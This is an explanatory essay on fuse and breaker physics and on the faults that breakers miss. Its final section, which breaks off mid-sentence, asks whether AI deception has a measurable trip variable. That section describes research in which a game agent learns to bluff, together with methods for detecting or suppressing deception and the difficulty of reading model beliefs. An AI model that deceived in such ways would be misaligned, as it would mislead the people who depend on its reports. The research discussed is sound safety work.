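# Why fuses work, and whether AI danger has anything comparable to measure

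## How a fuse works and why it needs no judgement

A fuse is a safety device that cuts an electric circuit when too much current flows through it. It contains a thin strip or wire of metal between two terminals in a small housing. The strip is in series with the wiring it protects, so the same current flows through and heats both. Because the strip is thinner than the wiring, or made of a metal that melts more easily, too much current melts it while the wiring is still only warm. This breaks the circuit and stops the current.

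An overcurrent is a current above what a conductor can carry without its insulation overheating. An overload produces one when too many appliances draw on the same circuit, and a short circuit produces a much larger one when two conductors touch. Nobody has to judge the circuit in either case. Every protective device acts when a particular quantity, called its trip variable, crosses a set value. For a fuse, that variable is current, taken together with how long it flows.

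Like a fuse, an automatic cut-off for artificial intelligence would need a trip variable, meaning a quantity that an instrument can measure while the system runs, with a threshold past which stopping the system is right. This section explains the physics of the fuse first because it sets the standard for judging whether any of the dangers considered here (deception, dangerous capability and harmful intent) has such a variable.

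### Why the thin wire melts

A wire resists the current in it, and the energy spent against that resistance turns into heat. James Prescott Joule, in *On the Heat evolved by Metallic Conductors of Electricity* (1841), measured how much. He took two copper wires of equal length and different thickness, coiled each one in a jar with nine ounces of water, and sent the same current through both for an hour. The water around the thin wire warmed by 3.4 degrees Fahrenheit and the water around the thick wire by 1.3. When he compared the resistances of the two wires directly, they stood at 3.4 to 1.27. Iron wire and a thread of mercury in a glass tube gave the same proportion. When Joule varied the current instead, the heat rose with its square. In modern notation,

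P = I²R

where P is the heat produced per second, I the current and R the resistance. The square has practical consequences: a current 35 percent above the rating of a wire produces 82 percent more heat, and a current of twice the rating produces four times as much.

From this one can work out the current that melts a wire of a given thickness. Take a wire of diameter d. Its cross-section is πd²/4, so a unit length of it has the resistance 4ρ/(πd²), where ρ is the resistivity of the metal. The heat that the current produces in that length each second is therefore

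I² × 4ρ/(πd²)

The wire loses heat through its surface, and a unit length has the surface πd. If each unit of surface gives off an amount of heat h per second when the metal is at its melting point, the loss is

πd × h

A wire that only just reaches its melting point, and stays there, loses exactly as much heat as it produces. Equating the two expressions and solving for the current gives

I = (π/2) × √(h/ρ) × d^(3/2) = a × d^(3/2)

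This is Preece's law, named after William Henry Preece, an engineer at the British Post Office, which then ran the country's telegraphs. Bevan gives it in the same form in *Wire Fusing*, with electrical conductivity in place of resistivity, and adds that it holds for long wires in free air. The constant a accounts for all the relevant properties of the metal.

Ness Engineering's *Fuse Equations* lists the constant *a* as 10,244 for copper, with the diameter in inches and the current in amperes. For a copper wire 0.01 inch thick (about a quarter of a millimetre), the diameter to the power 3/2 is 0.001, so the melting current is 10,244 × 0.001, or about 10.2 A. A copper wire twice as thick melts at about 29 A. The constants for tin and lead are 1,642 and 1,379, so 0.01-inch wires of those metals melt at about 1.6 A and 1.4 A.

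The engineer George Forbes, in *On the relation which ought to subsist between the strength of an electric current …* (1884), derived the same 3/2-power law for bare wires but found that thin ones do not obey it. He coated three wires with beeswax, which melted at 58 °C, and slowly raised the current in each until the wax ran. For diameters between 0.58 and 1.58 mm, the current needed to melt the wax grew almost in proportion to the diameter. He reasoned that thin wires lose their heat mainly to moving air, and that this loss hardly depends on thickness, while thick wires lose more by radiation, which depends on surface area.

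The current needed to melt a wire also depends on its length. Forbes reported that a lead wire 1.28 mm thick melted at 9.5 A when it was 30 cm long and at nearly 17 A when it was 2.5 cm long. The short wire needed more current because the cold clamps at its ends drew the heat away. Someone else had made these measurements, and Forbes would not vouch for their accuracy. Preece knew of the limits, and his last paper on the subject, *On the heating effects of electric currents. No. III* (1888), gives his final constants for wires of such thickness that they follow the law strictly. The 10.2 A for a quarter-millimetre wire is therefore an estimate, and a short piece in a holder could carry much more.

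None of this affects how a fuse works in service. Its maker can set the rating by melting samples, so an error in the formula means some extra trials. The error doesn't change the current at which the strip melts.

### Short faults and I²t

Preece's law leaves out time. According to Douglas Brooks's *Onderdonk's and Preece's Equations* in PCD&F, Preece raised the current in a sample until it glowed bright red and recorded the reading just before the metal melted, regardless of how long this took. Time is critical in a short circuit, where the current may reach hundreds or thousands of amperes and the wire overheats before it can lose much heat.

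Brooks and Johannes Adam work through this case in an earlier PCD&F article. They assume that all the heat stays in the metal. Over a time t the current then puts I²Rt of energy into the wire, and the temperature rises by an amount that depends on the wire's mass and on the specific heat of the metal. A longer wire has more resistance and more mass in equal measure, so length drops out. A thicker wire benefits twice, since it has less resistance and also more metal to warm. The result is

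I²t = k²A²

where A is the cross-section and k a constant that depends on the metal, its starting temperature and the highest temperature allowed. The left-hand side, current squared multiplied by time, measures the heating that a fault delivers to a conductor. Engineers call it simply I²t. When the current varies during the fault, one adds up its square from moment to moment, and the journal paper *Conductor fusing and gapping for bond wires* calls that sum the action.

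The constant k can be worked out from quantities that any physics laboratory can measure. For copper the derivation by Brooks and Adam leads to

k² = (cD/αρ) × ln[(234.5 + T₂)/(234.5 + T₁)]

Here c is the specific heat of copper (385 J per kg per degree), D its density (8,900 kg/m³), ρ its resistivity at 20 °C (1.75 × 10⁻⁸ ohm-metres) and α the fraction by which the resistivity rises per degree (0.00393). T₁ and T₂ are the starting and final temperatures in °C. The formula has a logarithm because copper's resistivity rises as it heats up. PVC, the plastic around most household cable, is conventionally limited to 70 °C in continuous service and 160 °C briefly during a fault. With those two temperatures, k is about 114 for areas in square millimetres, and wiring engineers use 115.

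Take a common household cable with copper conductors of 2.5 mm² and PVC insulation. It withstands

(115 × 2.5)² ≈ 82,700 A²s

A fault current of 1,000 A delivers 1,000,000 A²s every second, so the protective device must clear it within about 0.08 seconds, or four cycles of 50 Hz mains. At 2,000 A, the device has a quarter of that time, 0.02 seconds.

The same equation describes the fuse, with the melting point of copper in place of the limit for PVC. By Brooks and Adam's figures, the 0.01 inch copper wire, starting at 20 °C, reaches its melting point after about 213 A²s. A current of 100 A does this in about 0.02 seconds. The cable can withstand nearly four hundred times as many A²s before its insulation is damaged.

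In practice that margin is smaller. Metal at its melting point needs more heat to melt, and after the strip parts, an electric arc can briefly carry current across the gap. Makers pack larger fuses with sand to quench the arc. For each fuse they publish a melting I²t and a larger clearing I²t, which covers the whole period until the current stops. An engineer picks a fuse whose clearing I²t is below the cable's limit. The fuse must also be able to break the fault current. Fuses for North American homes commonly have a breaking capacity of 10,000 A.

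Onderdonk's equation assumes that no heat escapes, which cannot hold for long. Published versions usually warn against using it beyond ten seconds, and Adam puts the limit on a circuit board at one or two. In slow overloads, the outcome depends on how heat escapes, as in Preece's law. Real fuses have to cope with both extremes and everything between. The maker plots each type's melting time against the current, and the installer chooses from the plots. At twice its rated current, a fast fuse may open in a tenth of a second, while a slow one takes tens of seconds.

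### The circuit breaker

Many homes now have circuit breakers, which do the same job as fuses but can be reset. In *New Technology for Preventing Residential Electrical Fires*, a paper from the US Consumer Product Safety Commission, Lee, Trotta and King describe a breaker with two trip mechanisms. The thermal trip is a strip of two bonded metals that expand by different amounts when heated. Current above the rating heats the strip, which bends until it releases a latch and a spring drives the contacts apart. Like a fuse, the thermal trip responds to I²t. The magnetic trip is an electromagnet that releases the latch without needing to heat up, once the current reaches about 8 to 12 times the rating or more.

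UL 489, the American standard for such breakers, limits how long the thermal trip may take. A 15 A or 20 A breaker must open within two minutes at 200 percent of its rating and within one hour at 135 percent. A 15 A breaker may therefore carry 30 A for up to two minutes, or 20.25 A for up to an hour. The I²t is 108,000 A²s for the two-minute overload and about 1,476,000 A²s for the hour-long one. The larger total doesn't make the wire dangerously hot because the wire gives off most of its heat to its surroundings during the hour.

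The delay is also deliberate. Refrigerator compressors and incandescent lamps briefly draw several times their running current when they start, and a breaker that opened at every such surge would be useless. For the same reason, manufacturers set the magnetic trip of 15 A and 20 A household breakers high, usually between 140 and 225 A according to Lee and colleagues. A lower setting would catch more faults but also cause more nuisance trips when appliances start. The manufacturer chooses the balance between the two when it sets the breaker at the factory.

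In a fuse, the same part senses the current and breaks the circuit, so it cannot do one without the other. A breaker needs a latch, a spring and contacts that all move when they should, and Lee and colleagues acknowledge that this may make it less reliable than a fuse.

### From the telegraph to the house

The first fuses protected telegraph equipment from lightning. Louis Breguet, a French instrument maker, recommended placing a length of thinner conductor ahead of telegraph stations, which would melt in a strike and spare the apparatus inside. By 1864, fusible wires and foils were in use on telegraph cables and lighting installations. In *On the heating effects of electric currents* (1884), William Henry Preece also wanted a wire that would carry ordinary signals and melt under a surge, and he listed fusible thin wires among the lightning protectors then in use. At that stage he was measuring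 the current at which a wire begins to glow, at about 525 °C, as he explained in *On the heating effects of electric currents. No II* (1887). The constants for melting followed in 1888.

The Royal Society heard Preece's first paper on 27 March 1884. Forbes, who had already seen Preece's results, read his own paper to the Society of Telegraph-Engineers and Electricians the same day. Forbes was thinking of electric lighting, particularly the very large currents a city would need.

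Thomas Edison and his British rival Joseph Swan had brought the fuse into lighting circuits a few years earlier. GlobalSpec's *Practical Power System Protection* dates Edison's patent for a "lead safety wire" to 1881, though another account dates his fuse patent to 1890. The GlobalSpec text also reports a claim that Swan had strips of tin foil at work in Lord Armstrong's house by late 1880. Those fuses protected the lamps, which cost 25 shillings apiece. Protecting the wiring became the aim only as distribution systems grew and conductors began to fail after short circuits. A small wood-and-brass fuse from about 1883 was already meant to guard against overheated wires and fire, according to The Henry Ford's museum record, *Edison Size #1 Safety Fuse*. The breaker followed in the 1920s. Lee and colleagues credit it to Westinghouse, while a German patent from the same decade credits Hugo Stotz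 with the ancestor of the present household type.

### What the current stands for

A fuse protects against heat, which can destroy insulation and set fire to a house. It does this by measuring current, the direct cause of that heat, but the same current can leave one wire cool and make another dangerously hot. This difference between the hazard and what the fuse measures matters for any comparison.

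Forbes's calculations show that you cannot tell how hot a cable is from its current alone. For a cable carrying 500 A inside a thick layer of gutta-percha, a natural latex then used as insulation, he found that the cable would take at least an hour and 21 minutes, and in reality many hours, to warm up fully. This explained why cables that seemed unaffected after a few hours' running were hot and soft after twenty-four or thirty. He also found, to his surprise, that a coat of insulation usually lets a wire carry more current without overheating, because it enlarges the surface that gives off heat.

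The same current heats a fuse's metal strip and the wire it protects, by the same law, and the strip is designed to reach its limit first. Thermometers in every metre of cable would measure the hazard more directly, but the fuse comes close. It is less accurate when its surroundings differ from the cable's. A fuse rated at 1 A at 25 °C may open at 0.8 A in a space at 100 °C, and carry 10 or 20 percent more than its rating at −40 °C, so a fuse box in a cold cellar gives a cable in a hot roof space slightly less protection than the fuse's rating suggests. Some dangerous faults produce no overcurrent, and a fuse does not respond to them.

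### Six conditions

A fuse needs no judgement at the moment of a fault because six things are true of it and of the current it carries. Anyone proposing an automatic cut-off for another danger can check whether the same six things are true there.

1. The quantity lies on the path to the harm. Current makes the heat that ruins the insulation, so whatever stops the current stops the damage. The age of a house may well go along with electrical fires, and it could tell an inspector where to look first, but there is no switch that acts on it.

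2. Engineers know the safe limit independently of the accidents they want to prevent. The figure of 115 for PVC cable comes from the properties of copper and of a plastic, and nobody had to burn down houses to find it. Forbes could calculate in 1884 what conductor would carry 70,000 A, enough for 100,000 lamps, before anyone had built such a thing: if buried, a sheet of copper one centimetre thick and 28 metres wide. He could also show that a rule he believed the fire insurers had adopted, 1,000 A for every square inch of cross-section, was wrong. It kept small wires to a tenth of a degree of warming and let large ones become red-hot.

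3. More of the quantity is always worse. For a given wire and a given time, extra current means extra heat, without exception, so a single limit can separate the safe side from the unsafe one. Blood pressure is different, since a patient can be in danger from too little of it. Duration has to come into the reckoning, because a motor's starting surge does no harm and the same current for an hour might, but I²t rises with both.

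4. What the device guards against cannot go round it. The strip is part of the circuit, and no current reaches the sockets by another way. People can go round it, however. Lee and colleagues describe householders who ran out of spare fuses and bypassed the holder, and early fuses of different ratings were the same size, so that a 20 A fuse fitted where the wiring called for 15 A. Makers later gave fuses of different ratings different shapes. That was a defence against the owner of the house. The current had never needed one.

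5. The device acts before the damage. The strip has to melt, and the arc has to go out, while the cable is still below the temperature at which its insulation fails. Engineers can check this in advance by comparing two numbers in the same unit. A smoke alarm does useful work without meeting this condition, but by the time it sounds something is already burning.

6. The thing measured does not react to being measured. A fuse adds a little resistance and so lowers the current by a trifle. Apart from that, a short circuit runs the same course whether there is a fuse in the line or not. An overload does not settle at 14.9 A because the limit is 15. A burglar who knows where the sensors are will choose another window, and so a burglar alarm that worked perfectly in tests may not work against burglars.

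It is easier to do without judgement because cutting the power is usually safe and causes little trouble. A false alarm leaves a room dark until someone replaces the fuse. There are exceptions, such as a ventilator beside a hospital bed or a pump that feeds fire hoses, but in an ordinary house one can set the limit cautiously and put up with an occasional interruption. If each interruption caused serious losses, people would press for a higher limit, or for someone to inspect the fault and judge whether to cut the power.

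Nobody has to decide anything while the wire is heating up, because people made the necessary judgements beforehand. Somebody chose how hot PVC may become, somebody wrote the two-minute and one-hour limits into UL 489, and an electrician matched the breaker to the cable. They all had time to think and relied on measurements that others could repeat.

### Terms for the AI cases

An AI model is a computer program whose behaviour comes mainly from training on large amounts of data rather than from rules written by a programmer. An agent is an AI model that acts through tools such as a browser, a terminal or a network connection. Deception occurs when a model causes, on purpose, a belief that it represents as false. At least two terms in this definition, "on purpose" and "represents", refer to things that no meter can measure directly. A dangerous capability is the ability to do or assist serious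 harm, whether or not anyone uses it. Harmful intent is a purpose to cause harm, which a user may hold or an observer may attribute to a model.

A false trip occurs when a device or detector acts although there is no danger, as when a breaker opens because a refrigerator has started. A miss is a failure to act when there is danger. The base rate is the share of cases in which the danger is present. If one request in ten thousand to an AI model is harmful, the base rate of harmful requests is 0.01 percent.

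## Electrical dangers that fuses and breakers miss

Overcurrent is only one way wiring can start a fire. The heat produced at any point in a circuit is I²R, and a fuse or breaker responds only to I. If a loose screw raises the resistance R at one spot, that spot can get hot enough to start a fire while the current stays normal. A cable can also overheat at a normal current if something covering it traps the heat. An electric shock can kill at a current hundreds of times too small to blow a fuse.

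### Overheating at ordinary currents

Shea (2006), in *Identifying Causes for Certain Types of Electrically Initiated Fires in Residential Circuits*, reproduced several such faults in the laboratory at Eaton, a maker of circuit breakers. In one experiment he coiled most of an eight-foot extension cord, wrapped the coil in a cotton rug and ran 14.3 A through it for about eight hours each working day. The cord's packaging listed a limit of 13 A. The insulation inside the coil levelled off at 165 °C, then got hotter as it deteriorated, and after 100 hours of current the rug caught fire. A 15 A breaker would not have tripped, because the current was below its rating.

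Shea also coiled ordinary household cable and covered part of the coil with glass-fibre insulation. Cables are rated on the assumption that they can shed their heat. At its rated current, the coiled cable exceeded its 90 °C limit, whether the coil had 5, 10 or 20 turns. At 18 A, a fifth above the rating, coils of 20 turns caught fire in three tests out of five. The 20 A breaker on the circuit opened only after the cable had arced for 0.3 to 0.6 seconds.

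Owners who fit oversized fuses or bypass them add to the problem. A 20 A fuse lets 20 A flow through wiring meant for 15 A, and that current produces 78 percent more heat in the wire than 15 A would. Lee and colleagues note that some people bypassed a fuse because it opened often, so frequent tripping, justified or not, could leave the circuit unprotected. The practice is not purely historical, since *Arc-Fault Circuit Interrupters* (2017), a paper from the National Association of Home Builders, uses 2011 housing figures to suggest that about a fifth of American homes still had fuses.

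### Series arcs and glowing connections

An electric arc is a continuous discharge through air or another insulator. According to Lee and colleagues, an arc needs at least 350 V to jump an air gap and keep going. On a 120 V household circuit, arcs therefore usually form only where two conductors touch loosely or where scorched insulation has a track of carbon on it.

A series arc forms where a wire feeding an appliance has broken or worked loose and the current jumps the gap. The appliance still limits the current. A 60 W lamp on 120 V draws half an ampere, and an arc in its cord lowers that slightly by adding resistance. The current is therefore too low to activate either the thermal or the magnetic trip of a breaker.

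Such an arc releases little energy, about one joule per half-cycle of the mains at 5 A by Shea's estimate. But hot PVC gives off flammable gases, and a mixture of fuel gas and air typically needs less than a thousandth of a joule to ignite. When Shea made and broke the contact inside one conductor of a lamp cord, the insulation smoked and then burst into flame. The arc only had to ignite the plastic, which then supplied most of the heat. He started fires this way with as little as 1.7 A.

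A loose connection can also overheat with no visible arc. William Meese and Robert Beausoliel described this condition in the National Bureau of Standards' *Exploratory Study of Glowing Electrical Connections* (1977), having found no earlier published account of it. They attached copper and aluminium wires to wall sockets with loose steel screws and passed ordinary household currents through them. Tight connections never glowed, but loose ones glowed in every one of more than 100 attempts, in some cases with the screw only an eighth of a turn looser than lightly tightened.

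A glowing joint gave off as much as 35 W in a circuit carrying 15 A, and as much as 5 W at 0.8 A. One can work out what the larger figure does to the current. A heater that draws 15 A from a 120 V supply has a resistance of 8 ohms. A joint that turns 15 A into 35 W has a resistance of 35/15², or about 0.16 ohms. With the joint in the circuit, the current is

120 / (8 + 0.16) ≈ 14.7 A

The fault has lowered the current by 2 percent, so a fuse is slightly further from melting than before.

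Metal socket boxes inside an insulated test wall got hotter than 230 °C, and one joint in the open air kept glowing for over 100 hours while Meese and Beausoliel switched the current on and off. Lights and appliances on the circuit still worked normally, so a householder would have had no warning either.

The Bureau had made no field studies and could say only that the necessary conditions seemed likely to arise in real houses. Fire investigations give this some support. UL (2001), a report from the testing organisation Underwriters Laboratories, cites a government study of 149 fires that began in home electrical systems. Sockets and switches accounted for 29 of them, and where investigators could find a cause, it was most often a loose connection, though they could not tell how many of those connections had glowed.

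Later experiments explained how such a small current can produce so much heat. When a loose copper joint vibrates under load, a layer of copper oxide grows between the two surfaces. Copper oxide conducts better when hot, so the current concentrates in the hottest path and heats it further. According to UL's summary of their 1991 paper, Sletbak and colleagues found a thin glowing filament at 1,200 to 1,300 °C and concluded that it could form even where the appliance holds the current below 1 A. Shea measured about 1,200 °C in filaments roughly 0.05 mm thick.

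Shea was surprised to find that the glow lasted longest at low currents. It persisted well between 0.9 and 4 A and was hard to sustain above 13 A. The power in the joint rose with current, from 7 W at 0.9 A to 25 W at 5 A, but the filament was hot enough to break down insulation at every current he tried. Unlike an overloaded wire, which always becomes more dangerous as current rises, a loose joint has no safe level of current that a breaker could enforce, short of leaving the circuit off.

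### Short circuits too weak for the magnetic trip

A breaker's magnetic trip is meant to stop short circuits, but some short circuits draw too little current to trigger it. The current depends on the resistance of all the wire between the supply and the fault, and a long run of thin cable can have enough resistance to keep the current below the trip level.

Lee and colleagues report that in 1992 UL measured how much current a short circuit could draw at 1,590 sockets in 80 American homes. The Electronic Industries Association paid for the study to find out whether breakers could trip at a lower current. Sockets on 15 A circuits could deliver 300 A on average, but the spread was wide. A magnetic trip set at 150 A would have acted on a short circuit at 84 percent of the sockets, and one set at 195 A at 69 percent. For a fault at the far end of a six-foot appliance cord, the shares fell to 78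 and 56 percent.

These figures are for a solid contact between the conductors. An arc between them adds resistance and conducts in bursts. One manufacturer estimates that this has the same effect as raising the trip level by 50 A. A breaker set at 150 A would then trip at fewer than 69 percent of sockets. The thermal trip would catch a steady fault of this size, but an intermittent one may never last long enough to bend the strip. Shea drove a blade through a two-wire cord on a circuit that could supply 125 A, and the arc sputtered without tripping a standard 20 A breaker.

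Every socket in the survey could deliver more than 75 A, so a magnetic trip at that level would have covered them all, but it would also have opened when some appliances were switched on. When engineers at the US Consumer Product Safety Commission (CPSC) turned on 1,800 W of cold filament lamps, they recorded a surge that peaked at 150 A, or roughly 106 A on the averaged scale used for breaker ratings. *Arc Fault Circuit Interrupters*, from the National Electrical Manufacturers Association (NEMA), whose members make breakers, reports that a proposal to lower the trip level to 85 A failed because it would have caused unwanted tripping. The proposal was for the 1993 edition of the National Electrical Code, the model wiring rules that most American states adopt.

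The weakest short circuits and the strongest harmless surges overlap in current, so no magnetic trip setting avoids both misses and false trips. A more accurate breaker would not help, because the current is the same in both cases.

### A second simple quantity: leakage

To detect electric shock, engineers found another quantity to measure, the difference between the currents in the line and the neutral. These two conductors carry the working current in a household circuit. In a healthy circuit, all the current that leaves through one returns through the other. If someone standing on damp ground touches a live part, some of the current returns through that person's body and the earth instead.

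A residual-current device measures the difference between the current flowing out through one conductor and the current returning through the other. Both conductors pass through a ring of magnetic material, and their magnetic effects cancel when the currents are equal. Any imbalance magnetises the ring and produces a signal in a coil wound around it, which opens the switch. In the United States, where the device is called a ground-fault circuit interrupter, the version for protecting people trips at about 6 mA, or 1/2,500 of the current in a fully loaded 15 A circuit.

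This comes close to the standard set by the fuse, because the leakage is the current that passes through the victim, and physiologists can establish, without waiting for accidents in homes, how much of it a heart withstands. False trips occur because all wiring leaks a little and the leakage of several appliances adds up. In support of the device, NEMA reports that deaths by electrocution in the United States fell from almost 900 in 1983 to 650 ten years later, and that those involving consumer products fell from about 400 to just over 200. Homes and appliances also changed in other ways over those years, so we cannot credit the device with the whole decline.

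The device detects a difference between the current going out and the current coming back, so it misses faults that leave the two equal. Someone who touches the line and the neutral at the same time, while insulated from the earth, becomes part of the circuit like any lamp, and the device stays closed while the person receives a shock. It also misses an arc between the two conductors. In Shea's tests, a ground-fault breaker failed to trip when the blade cut a two-wire cord. With a three-wire cord, where the current could escape into the earth wire, it tripped in less than half a cycle.

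### Inferring an arc from the shape of the current

Measuring the size of the current or the leakage can't distinguish a dangerous arc from normal use. From the late 1990s, manufacturers therefore sold breakers called arc-fault circuit interrupters, which infer an arc from the pattern of the current over time. They catch faults that other breakers miss, but they also introduce a new kind of error, because harmless appliances can produce similar patterns and trip them.

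Lee and colleagues describe how an early model worked. A sensor measured the current to the appliances. A filter removed the regular 60 Hz flow of the mains and passed the frequencies typical of arcs. An amplifier strengthened the remaining signal, and a logic circuit checked its size and duration. If both matched the pattern of a dangerous arc, the circuit energised an electromagnet that opened the breaker. Later designs could do the same in software.

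The American standard for these devices, UL 1699, requires them to trip if eight arcing half-cycles occur within half a second. Mains current at 60 Hz changes direction 120 times a second, so each half-cycle lasts 8.3 milliseconds and half a second contains 60 of them. In an ordinary heater the current rises and falls smoothly through each half-cycle, while in an arc it typically flows for only part of the half-cycle, with little or no current before and after. The eight half-cycles need not be consecutive, because an arc often goes out for a half-cycle or two and then restarts.

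Many healthy appliances break up the current too. Motor brushes, thermostats and wall switches routinely make small arcs. A lamp dimmer holds back the current for part of each half-cycle, which is close to the standard's description of an arc. Manufacturers also rely on the fact that a motor or dimmer repeats nearly the same current pattern every cycle, while a dangerous arc is erratic. UL 1699 requires tests against six groups of loads that might cause a false trip, including dimmers, computer power supplies, lamps burning out and an arc on a neighbouring circuit. Other tests check that the device still detects a dangerous arc while appliances are running.

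CPSC staff ran early production models through more than 25 tests for false trips and four for arc detection, and every device passed. Detecting the pattern also made the devices more sensitive. An arc-fault interrupter could trip on arcs of about 70 A, below the magnetic trip level that would have worked at every socket in the 1992 survey, without tripping on the surge from cold lamps.

Homes contain more kinds of appliance than any test list covers, and some of them trip arc-fault breakers by imitating a dangerous arc. The Minnesota Department of Labor and Industry's *Electrical Fires and Arc-Fault Circuit Interrupter Protection* (2017) supports the devices but acknowledges that the technology is not perfect, and it lists treadmills, televisions and fluorescent lights among the things that have caused such trips. Some other trips happened because electricians had let two circuits share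 a neutral wire, which set off the leakage sensor built into many of these breakers.

Arc-fault circuit interrupters can also miss dangers. Eight half-cycles take at least 67 milliseconds, and Lee and colleagues acknowledge that an arc may ignite something before the device acts. UL 1699 states explicitly that the devices are not intended to detect glowing connections. The reason may be that, in Shea's recordings, the current through a glowing joint was smooth and continuous, much like the current through a sound joint.

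UL's 2001 report examined whether an arc-fault breaker might detect a glowing connection anyway. Cutler-Hammer, a breaker manufacturer, commissioned the work and supplied most of the sockets and switches. The engineers made loose connections on steel screws, powered 1,500 W heaters through them until the joints glowed, and left them undisturbed. Each circuit had an arc-fault breaker that also tripped at 30 mA of leakage to earth.

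| Fitting | Tests | Breaker tripped | Fault ended another way | No trip by the end of the test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Socket | 16 | 9 | 6 (wire burned through) | 1 (stopped after 35 hours) |
| Switch | 8 | 1 | 7 (heat warped the switch until its contacts opened) | 0 |
| Lampholder | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The breaker tripped in 10 of the 25 tests. UL attributes these trips to the leakage sensor, which detected current escaping to the earth wire after the hot joint had damaged the surrounding insulation, rather than detecting the glow itself. The lampholder had no earth connection, so current could not leak to earth there. UL notes that it kept the wires apart and used plastic boxes, which made a trip less likely than in many real installations. Even so, a fitting hot enough to ruin its own insulation may set fire to something nearby before the breaker trips, and the tests did not measure how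 often that would happen.

### The dispute over false trips and benefit

The 1999 edition of the National Electrical Code required arc-fault protection for bedroom circuits in new homes from 2002, and later editions extended it to most living areas. The trade associations for builders, who have to buy the devices, and manufacturers, who sell them, have argued over the requirement ever since. The Minnesota paper puts the price of an arc-fault breaker at $38 to $43, against about $4 for a standard one. For a house with 12 circuits, the difference is between $400 and $470, or about 0.15 percent of the median price of a new home in 2015. NEMA puts the share at less than 0.1 percent.

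The home builders' main objection is that the rule protects new homes, while most electrical fires occur in older ones. NAHB cites a 1987 government study in which 85 percent of electrical fires occurred in homes more than 20 years old. Newer homes have more sockets and so need fewer extension cords, and their cables run further from the wall surface, out of reach of most nails. NAHB also quotes a manufacturer's representative who told the code committee in 1998 that any benefit in new homes was "speculative at best", so the industry was divided at the start.

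NEMA replies that new homes become old ones and that owners seldom add such devices later. NAHB answers that the better wiring will still be there when the house is old. That is a good answer for nails, but a weaker one for frayed cords and loosened screws, which come from years of use.

The fire statistics are inconclusive. CPSC staff estimated an average of 41,500 fires a year from home electrical systems between 1989 and 1998, and the figure for 2010 to 2012 was 9,600. NAHB itself warns that the two periods are not comparable, because fire departments changed how they code their reports in between. It still argues that the committee would have had a weaker case if it had seen the later figure. CPSC's estimate that arc-fault devices could prevent half or more of electrical fires is a projection, not a count of fires prevented.

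NEMA says that nobody can count the fires that did not happen. This is true of individual fires, but researchers could still compare fire rates in homes of the same age with and without the devices. Neither association's paper makes this comparison.

Most of the evidence on false trips comes from the industry that sells the devices. NEMA's *Arc Fault Circuit Interrupters Critical to Home Appliance Fire Safety* (2023) announces a white paper stating that the code's requirements will cause no compatibility problems with appliances. NEMA's *A Deep Dive Into Interoperability Testing for Residential Fans* (2024) reports eight weeks of tests at Schneider Electric, another manufacturer, in which the devices worked with attic, bathroom and radon fans. Schneider submitted the results in support of extending the rule to attics and bathrooms. Both findings may be correct, but tests on fans chosen by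 a manufacturer are weak evidence about other appliances, such as treadmills.

Surveys of electricians come closer to ordinary use. EC&M's *How Effective Are AFCIs and GFCIs?*, a trade magazine article, covers two. In a 2022 survey of 100 Massachusetts contractors, arc faults accounted for 18 percent of calls about tripped breakers and defective devices for 4 percent. In a later survey across seven states, every contractor reported seeing evidence of dangerous arcing on calls about arc-fault devices. The Electrical Safety Foundation International, which ran the later survey with NEMA, then questioned contractors, designers and engineers in Georgia and South Carolina. Its *2025 AFCI and GFCI Performance Survey* (2025) attributes 84 percent of calls about tripped arc-fault devices to real arc faults.

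If that figure is right, most of these trips were justified. The other 16 percent includes overloads and short circuits, which should trip the breaker, so it is not a rate of false trips. Calls to an electrician also leave out trips that the householder resets and forgets, and arcs that the device missed.

The 84 percent also depends on what electricians concluded after the event. When a fuse blows, an electrician can add up the current drawn by the appliances on the circuit and compare the total with the fuse's rating. After an arc-fault trip, the electrician may find a charred wire. If there is none, the device may have reacted to a television or cut off a real arc before the arc left a mark, and the electrician has to judge which is more likely.

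## Arguments about whether AI danger can be measured

Makers of arc-fault breakers struggle to recognise a dangerous arc, but they agree on what an arc is. People still disagree about what counts as deception, dangerous capability or harmful intent, and nobody can build a meter for these until people agree on what they mean.

### What a meter for deception would have to read

Deception, as defined earlier, involves a belief and a purpose. *Experiments with Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception* (Sahbane, Ward and Åslund, 2023) uses definitions of both that Ward had developed with other colleagues, and these refer only to behaviour. An agent believes a statement if it acts as though it had observed the statement to be true, and would have acted differently if it had observed the statement to be false. It intends an outcome if the outcome is its reason for acting, so that it would have been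 willing to do something else if the outcome had been guaranteed anyway.

They illustrate this with a small game. A defender is strong nine times in ten and weak otherwise, and only the defender knows which. It either defends or retreats. An attacker sees the move and decides whether to attack, which benefits the attacker only if the defender is weak. The defender gets 2 points for escaping attack and 1 point for the move that suits its strength. A weak defender that retreats reveals its weakness and is attacked, so it gets only the 1 point for the suitable move. If it defends instead, the attacker assumes it is strong and stays away, so it gets 2 points.

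The bluff fits the definition. The attacker acts as though it had seen a strong defender, but the defender knows that it is weak. If the attacker were certain to stay away, the weak defender would retreat and collect 3 points, so it defended in order to keep the attacker away.

A program can verify all this because the game has only two cases. Sahbane and colleagues' program checks every possible situation, and they warn that this may become unworkable in larger problems. It would plainly be unworkable for a language model, which reads text in pieces called tokens. A vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about 10⁴⁷ different prompts of ten tokens each. The definition also depends on what the agent would have done in circumstances that never arose, whereas a fuse responds only to the current that actually flows through it.

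The agent's influence on the other party is a simpler quantity that does lie on the path to the harm. Sahbane and colleagues removed that influence during training. The agent became honest in the game above, but it learned nothing in a second game, where it could earn points only through its partner's bets. Teaching and lying both work by changing what someone believes, so more influence is not always worse, and a limit on influence would stop both.

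Their preferred method, called shielding, runs the full check on each new strategy and keeps the last safe one if the new one is deceptive. It produced the best honest strategy in both games. But it must start from a strategy already known to be safe, and the game must be small enough to check completely.

Other researchers choose a definition that is easier to apply. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (2026) counts a reply as a lie if someone told the model to deceive and it then got wrong a statement it otherwise gets right. Anyone can observe both conditions, so the definition is useful for comparing detectors. But it leaves out models that deceive without instructions, which a safety cut-off would most need to catch.

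### Whether a model has beliefs to read

Some critics think the question is misplaced, because a language model only predicts which token comes next. Emily Bender and colleagues called it a "stochastic parrot". In *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models* (2023), Levinstein and Herrmann reply that this argument confuses what a system is trained to do with how it does it, since keeping track of what is true may be a good way to predict text. In *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (2024), Herrmann and Levinstein compare training with evolution, which selected humans for reproduction and produced creatures that track the truth at least some of the time. They think only experiments can show whether models also track the truth.

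Even if models have beliefs, the usual ways of eliciting them from people don't carry over. Economists can pay people for honest forecasts. Suppose someone thinks that rain has probability p and announces the probability x. They receive 1 − (1 − x)² if it rains and 1 − x² if it stays dry. On average they can expect

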